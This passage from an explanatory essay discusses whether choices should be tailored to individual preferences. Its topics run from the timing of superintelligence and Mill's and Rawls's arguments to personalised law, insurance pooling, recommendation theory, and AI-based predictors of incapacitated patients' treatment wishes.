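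The case for a veto is that nobody should die because of a gamble they refused. However, a veto treats waiting as the default, and Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day while the world waits. The person with 8 years left could equally object that they will probably die because of the others' caution. Requiring a large majority is a compromise, but it still needs a default for when the world can't agree.

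In practice, nobody fully controls the date. Bostrom warns that a pause could become permanent, or could push development into secret military projects or countries with fewer safeguards. Delay could become permanent even without a ban, because if the people in charge were always healthy and middle-aged, each new group might prefer to wait a few more decades.

Better medicine could narrow the disagreement. Bostrom notes that effective anti-ageing treatments would make longer delays worthwhile, and they might arrive before superintelligence. If such a treatment gave the person with 8 years left another 32, their best launch date would move from now to 9 years from now, the same as the second person's. People could also choose individually whether to have the treatment, which they can't do with superintelligence.

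## Ethical arguments about asking each person

A treatment plan can be tailored to each patient, unlike the launch date of superintelligence, which has to be the same for everyone. When doctors, employers and governments could act on what people want, whether they ought to ask is partly an ethical question.

### Judgement, separate lives and welfare

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave two reasons for letting people run their own lives where they harm nobody else. People usually know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. They also develop their judgement by using it, so an outsider who chose better for them would still deprive them of that practice.

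Mill's first reason holds only where people do know better. A patient knows how much she hates blood tests, but not how likely she is to have a stroke. His second reason holds even if asking changes nothing. If every patient would choose option A after thinking about it, the value of individualising is zero, yet a doctor who simply imposed A would leave them no part in the decision. A doctor can leave the patient in charge without a questionnaire, by recommending A and accepting a refusal. The second reason therefore supports a right to refuse, but the case for asking everyone in detail depends on how much they would gain.

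John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians treat society as if it were one person. Someone can sensibly accept pain now for better health later because they get the benefit themselves, but if the benefit goes to someone else, the person in pain gets nothing in return. In the earlier example, 70 people gain 2 units each from A and 30 gain 4 each from B. Giving everyone A produces the larger total, but the 30 are not compensated for their loss. If people can have different options, nobody has to bear that loss.

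Rawls's argument also counts against asking people carelessly. If a questionnaire misclassifies 10% of each group, 7 people who prefer A get B instead and lose 2 units each. The larger gain to others does not compensate those 7 people. An adviser can reduce the problem by letting people overrule the result.

The welfare argument is that people do better with options that suit them. It assumes that satisfying people's reported preferences makes their lives go better, and there are several objections to that assumption.

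### When answers are a poor guide

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets of about equal average value. One had a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. People seem to focus on the size of the prize when naming a price and on the chance of winning when choosing. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering. If so, Mill's first reason often doesn't apply, because the person had no preference to know before being asked.

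A uniform recommendation has the same problem, because someone still has to decide how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed. If a panel averages survey answers, its recommendation will reflect any influence the questions had on those answers. If it relies on its own judgement, it substitutes the preferences of a few experts, which are also constructed.

An adviser can ask about a person's preferences in two ways and check whether the recommendation changes. If a patient should take warfarin according to both her standard gamble and her time trade-off, any difference between the two sets of utilities doesn't matter. If the two methods lead to different recommendations, the doctor can show her the conflict and let her think about it. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) compared this kind of work to that of an architect, who builds something with a client, rather than that of an archaeologist,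 who uncovers what was already there. Working this way gives the adviser more influence, so it is safest when the adviser has no stake in the answer.

Preferences can also adapt to deprivation. Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worried about people who have been poor, ill or under someone else's authority for so long that they expect little and say they are content.

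Suppose a treatment with unpleasant side effects is worthwhile for anyone who assigns a utility below 0.8 to living with their chronic pain. One patient, who has always had good care, assigns it 0.6. Another has the same pain but assigns it 0.9 because she has never had treatment and thinks pain is normal. Advice based on each patient's own utility would recommend the treatment only to the first patient, while a uniform recommendation might help both.

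Preferences that adapt to circumstances aren't always mistaken. People who become paralysed often build lives they value, and their ratings of their own quality of life may be more accurate than healthy people's guesses. Elster distinguished preferences that change without a person noticing from those the person deliberately changes. A doctor can't observe how a patient's preference formed, but can check whether the patient gives the same answer after learning that effective treatment exists and that they can have it.

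Nussbaum argues that governments should guarantee everyone a minimum level of certain capabilities, such as being able to eat well, and let people decide whether to use them. In Sen's example, someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person fasting could have eaten. On Nussbaum's view, the second patient should get a firm offer of treatment, which she may refuse.

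Other answers are mistaken. An adviser can correct factual mistakes before asking, as the decision aid did in the mammography survey. People may also misjudge how an outcome would feel, or answer in a panic. Asking again later can help, as can talking to someone who has lived with the outcome. Some errors will remain, but asking can still be worthwhile.

### The burden of choosing

Choosing takes time and can be distressing, particularly when one of the options might be fatal. But an adviser can find out what people prefer without making them decide. *Russell Paper on Separating and Pooling in Response to Consumer Financial Mistakes* distinguishes two choices for policymakers. One is whether to separate people by preference or pool them into a single choice. The other is whether to let individuals decide or leave decisions to intermediaries or rules.

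A doctor can ask what a patient minds most and then recommend a treatment, which takes the patient's preferences into account but leaves the doctor to do most of the work of choosing. The doctor can skip the questions when every plausible answer leads to the same treatment. A patient who would rather not decide can say so, and following that wish also respects her judgement. An institution with good enough data can ask even less of people by using the data to set a personalised default for each of them.

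People with little time or schooling are often the least likely to answer, as the Dutch pension funds found. Those who don't reply keep the shared option, but they can still lose out if the adviser also uses the replies to choose that option.

Suppose that 28 of the 70 people who prefer A reply, compared with 24 of the 30 who prefer B. Among those who replied, giving everyone B would produce 96 units and giving everyone A would produce 56, so the adviser makes B the default for those who didn't. Everyone who replied gets their best option. But 42 of the 48 who didn't reply prefer A, and each is 2 units worse off than if everyone had received A. The total rises from 140 units to 176, so an adviser who looks only at the total won't notice the harm. Keeping A as the default would raise the total to 236 and make nobody worse off.

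The adviser can discover that A is the better default only by getting answers from people who don't usually reply, which may mean paying interviewers to call or visit them. Even with the right default, asking helps only those who answer. If the people who answer are already better off, spending money on reaching the others will do more for equality than spending it on refining the questions.

### Personal data and common rules

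Information about what people want can also be used against them. A seller who learns that one customer would gain far more from a product than another can charge the first customer more. A hospital could use a patient's apparent willingness to forgo treatment as a reason to deny expensive care. Collecting only the answers relevant to the decision and deleting them afterwards reduces these risks, if whoever holds the data can be trusted to do so.

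Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat take tailoring much further in their book *Personalized Law* (2021), which proposes basing the legal rules each person faces on their personal data. In *What Is Personalized Law?* (2022), Ben-Shahar suggests that dangerous drivers could face lower speed limits, people prone to bad decisions could have longer to withdraw from contracts, and the minimum age for buying alcohol could depend on a personal safety score. Most of these examples tailor the law to risk or need, but the book's critics raise worries that also apply to tailoring by preference.

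Eidenmueller (2022), in *Why Personalized Law?*, argues that the best justification for personalised law is utilitarian. But he fears that a state that used detailed personal data to maximise welfare, without other limits, would end in a "totalitarian dystopia." He would rather states regulate how powerful companies personalise their treatment of people. The danger is smaller when an adviser asks people what they want than when a government infers it from their records, because people can decline to answer the adviser.

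A common rule can also express equality, as when everyone gets one vote, including those who don't care about voting. Ben-Shahar replies that treating people the same while ignoring relevant differences is itself unjust. *Personalization and Distributive Justice*, a chapter of the book, adds that if what people deserve and need depends on their attributes, a just system should treat them differently. But Ben-Shahar accepts that personalised rules are poorly suited to constitutional rights, whose value to society greatly exceeds their value to the holder. He also warns against classifying people as dangerous based on the effects of past discrimination.

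Endicott, in *Law is Impersonal*, rejects the book's analogy with medicine. Doctors treat patients one at a time, so uniform treatment has no value in itself, whereas the law often aims at uniformity, as when everyone must drive on the same side of the road. He does not object to more finely tailored general rules. If a parking fine is $39 for most drivers and $97 for those with high incomes, everyone is still under one rule they can read. But if an algorithm worked out each person's tax from their spending, nobody could see the reason for their bill.

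*The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024) argues that uniform rules can protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect. If two neighbours face the same rule and officials treat them differently, both can see that something is wrong. Individual medical advice can partly address this concern if the doctor shows the patient how her answers led to the recommendation and what would have changed it.

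Common terms also help people share risks. *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?* contrasts insurance as solidarity within a group with the commercial practice of charging people according to their own estimated risk. Suppose 100 people could each lose €10,000. Of these, 90 have a 1% risk and 10 have an 11% risk. A common premium of €200 per person would cover the expected claims. With individual pricing, each person in the first group would pay €100 and each person in the second would pay €1,100.

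Asking people how much cover they want can break up the pool even if the insurer never estimates anyone's risk. People who expect to claim will ask for full cover and many of the others will ask for less, which pushes the price of full cover towards €1,100. This is a good reason to make everyone contribute on the same terms, but it doesn't justify giving them all the same treatment when they fall ill. A health service can pool the costs and still let patients choose among the treatments it funds.

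### Recommending from partial answers

An adviser often knows some of a person's preferences and has to guess the rest. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2020), in *Tailored Recommendations*, work out how to fill the gaps using other people's preferences. They start from two principles:

- Acceptance: if the person has stated a preference for one option over another, the recommendation keeps it.
- Pareto: if all the other people prefer one option to another, the recommendation ranks them the same way.

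In the formal version, both principles also cover gambles among the options, so strength of preference can count. The theorem is that a recommendation satisfies both principles if and only if it follows one or more "virtual guides." A virtual guide is an imaginary adviser who agrees with everything the person has said and whose utility for each option is a weighted sum of the other people's utilities, with no negative weights. A recommendation that follows several guides ranks one option above another only when the guides agree.

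Suppose a woman has said that she prefers tablets to surgery, but has no view yet about injections. Two earlier patients rated all three treatments:

| | Tablets | Surgery | Injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Second patient | 0 | 10 | 7 |

The guide gives weight v to the first patient's ratings and weight w to the second's. It must rank tablets above surgery, as the woman does, so 10v must be larger than 10w. The first patient must therefore get more weight than the second.

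The guide's utility for injections exceeds its utility for surgery by 8v − 3w, which is positive whenever v is larger than w. Every possible guide therefore prefers injections to surgery. The recommendation also ranks injections above surgery, even though the woman has never compared them and the second patient prefers surgery. This is because the first patient's preference for injections is much stronger than the second patient's preference for surgery.

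The guides disagree about whether tablets or injections are better. Injections rank higher if w is more than two sevenths of v, and tablets rank higher if it is less. An adviser who follows all the guides would rule out surgery and leave the other two unranked, so the next question to ask is whether she would rather have tablets or injections.

If the woman had stated no preferences, the result would reduce to a version of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which doesn't determine the weights. Each preference she states narrows the range of possible weights. The adviser doesn't have to make an ethical judgement about whose utility counts for more, because the weights only describe which mixtures of other people resemble her.

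Commercial recommendation systems usually predict a user's missing ratings from those of similar users. Danan and colleagues show that this can violate the Pareto principle. In one of their examples, the usual method recommends one option over another even though both other users rated the second higher.

The two principles can also conflict. If both earlier patients had preferred surgery to tablets, a guide that was a weighted sum of their ratings could agree with the woman only if at least one weight were negative. Danan and colleagues therefore offer a weaker version of the Pareto principle, which applies only when all the others are indifferent between two options. This version allows negative weights, so an adviser can treat the preferences of people unlike the woman as evidence of what she would not want.

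An adviser who follows every possible guide will often leave options unranked. But Danan and colleagues prove that only this rule satisfies both principles and never reverses an earlier recommendation when the person states further preferences consistent with the old ones. A less cautious adviser can rank more options by following only some of the guides, but may later have to take back a recommendation.

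The set of possible guides depends on which preferences exist among the other people, not on how many people hold each one, so adding a thousand copies of the second patient would not change it. This limits the damage from duplicated fake ratings, but it also discards useful evidence. If 95% of people who prefer tablets to surgery also prefer tablets to injections, a doctor would want to know that before advising her.

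### People who cannot be asked

Some patients can no longer state their preferences. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagreed about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

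When a patient is incapacitated, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who tries to decide as the patient would have. This standard is called substituted judgment. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* contrasts it with the best interests standard, under which the surrogate chooses what would most promote the patient's overall well-being.

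Surrogates often guess wrong. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that across 16 studies using hypothetical cases, surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help.

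Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule drawn from surveys of the American public. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. Although it used only the patient's prognosis, the rule was right 78.5% of the time in the cases that allowed a comparison, about as often as surrogates who knew the patient (78.4%). These cases were probably easier than most, since many involved familiar situations such as a coma.

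In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate what treatment an incapacitated patient would have wanted, based on what similar people say they would want. To build it, researchers would survey many people about their treatment preferences in various situations and record characteristics such as age, education and religion. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the surveys would also cover people's values and relevant experiences.

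*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested this idea with data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Models predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the person's partner.

Critics object that population data are the wrong kind of evidence. Even if most women the 26-year-old's age would refuse tube feeding, she didn't base any of her decisions on that. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised version, the P4, which would train a language model on a patient's own emails, social media posts, health records or questionnaire answers.

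How much personal material helps is still uncertain. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite a study that simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. That figure is relative to people's own consistency, so if people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would be right 68% of the time, the same as the surrogates.

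*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports less encouraging results. On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect, simulations with rich personal data scored 0.748, those with no personal data scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Simulations with rich data weren't significantly more accurate than those given only demographic facts. Neither study was about end-of-life care. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4, a much older model than today's, on treatment choices and found that it was right about 70% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 53% with five of a patient's earlier answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

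Whether 70% is good enough depends on how bad each kind of error is. If wrongly ending life support is three times as bad for a patient as wrongly continuing it, doctors should end it only when the probability that she would refuse it is above 75%. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of American adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. That is exactly at the threshold, so even modest evidence about the individual could settle the decision.

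*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that the predictor is unnecessary if a patient left relevant evidence of her wishes and can't help if she left none. But evidence is often scattered. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that finds an old email in which a man says he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke. His family could then read the email and judge how much weight it deserves. Social media posts are weaker evidence because people often write them to impress others.

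Another objection is that a machine can't understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't require relatives to understand them either. If a grandfather told his family that he wouldn't want treatment in a coma, they can respect his wish without knowing his reasons.

Patients may also care about how others reach the decision. Some would hate for software to read their messages, and others would want their family to decide even if the family might guess wrong. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor voluntary and suggest running it on local computers to protect privacy. They also cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still prioritized their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

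Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that an accurate predictor of patients' preferences might leave families and doctors morally or even legally obliged to follow it, instead of considering the patient's best interests. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of using predictors. But they wanted to control how predictors were used, and worried that hospitals might use them to deny expensive care or that the predictions might be biased against minorities.

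It is also unclear whether a predictor should predict a patient's choices or her deeper values. A patient with a morbid fear of needles might have refused an intravenous drug that she needed to stay alive. Earp and colleagues would give her the drug because they want to follow her deeper values rather than every choice she would have made. That seems right for a phobia, but a doctor could misuse the same reasoning to dismiss a religious refusal of a blood transfusion as fear.

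People can settle some of these questions while they are still well. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that a predictor could draft a person's advance directive, a record of the treatment they would want, which the person would then correct and approve. The corrections would show where the predictor had misjudged the person, and doctors would have a record of what the person actually said.
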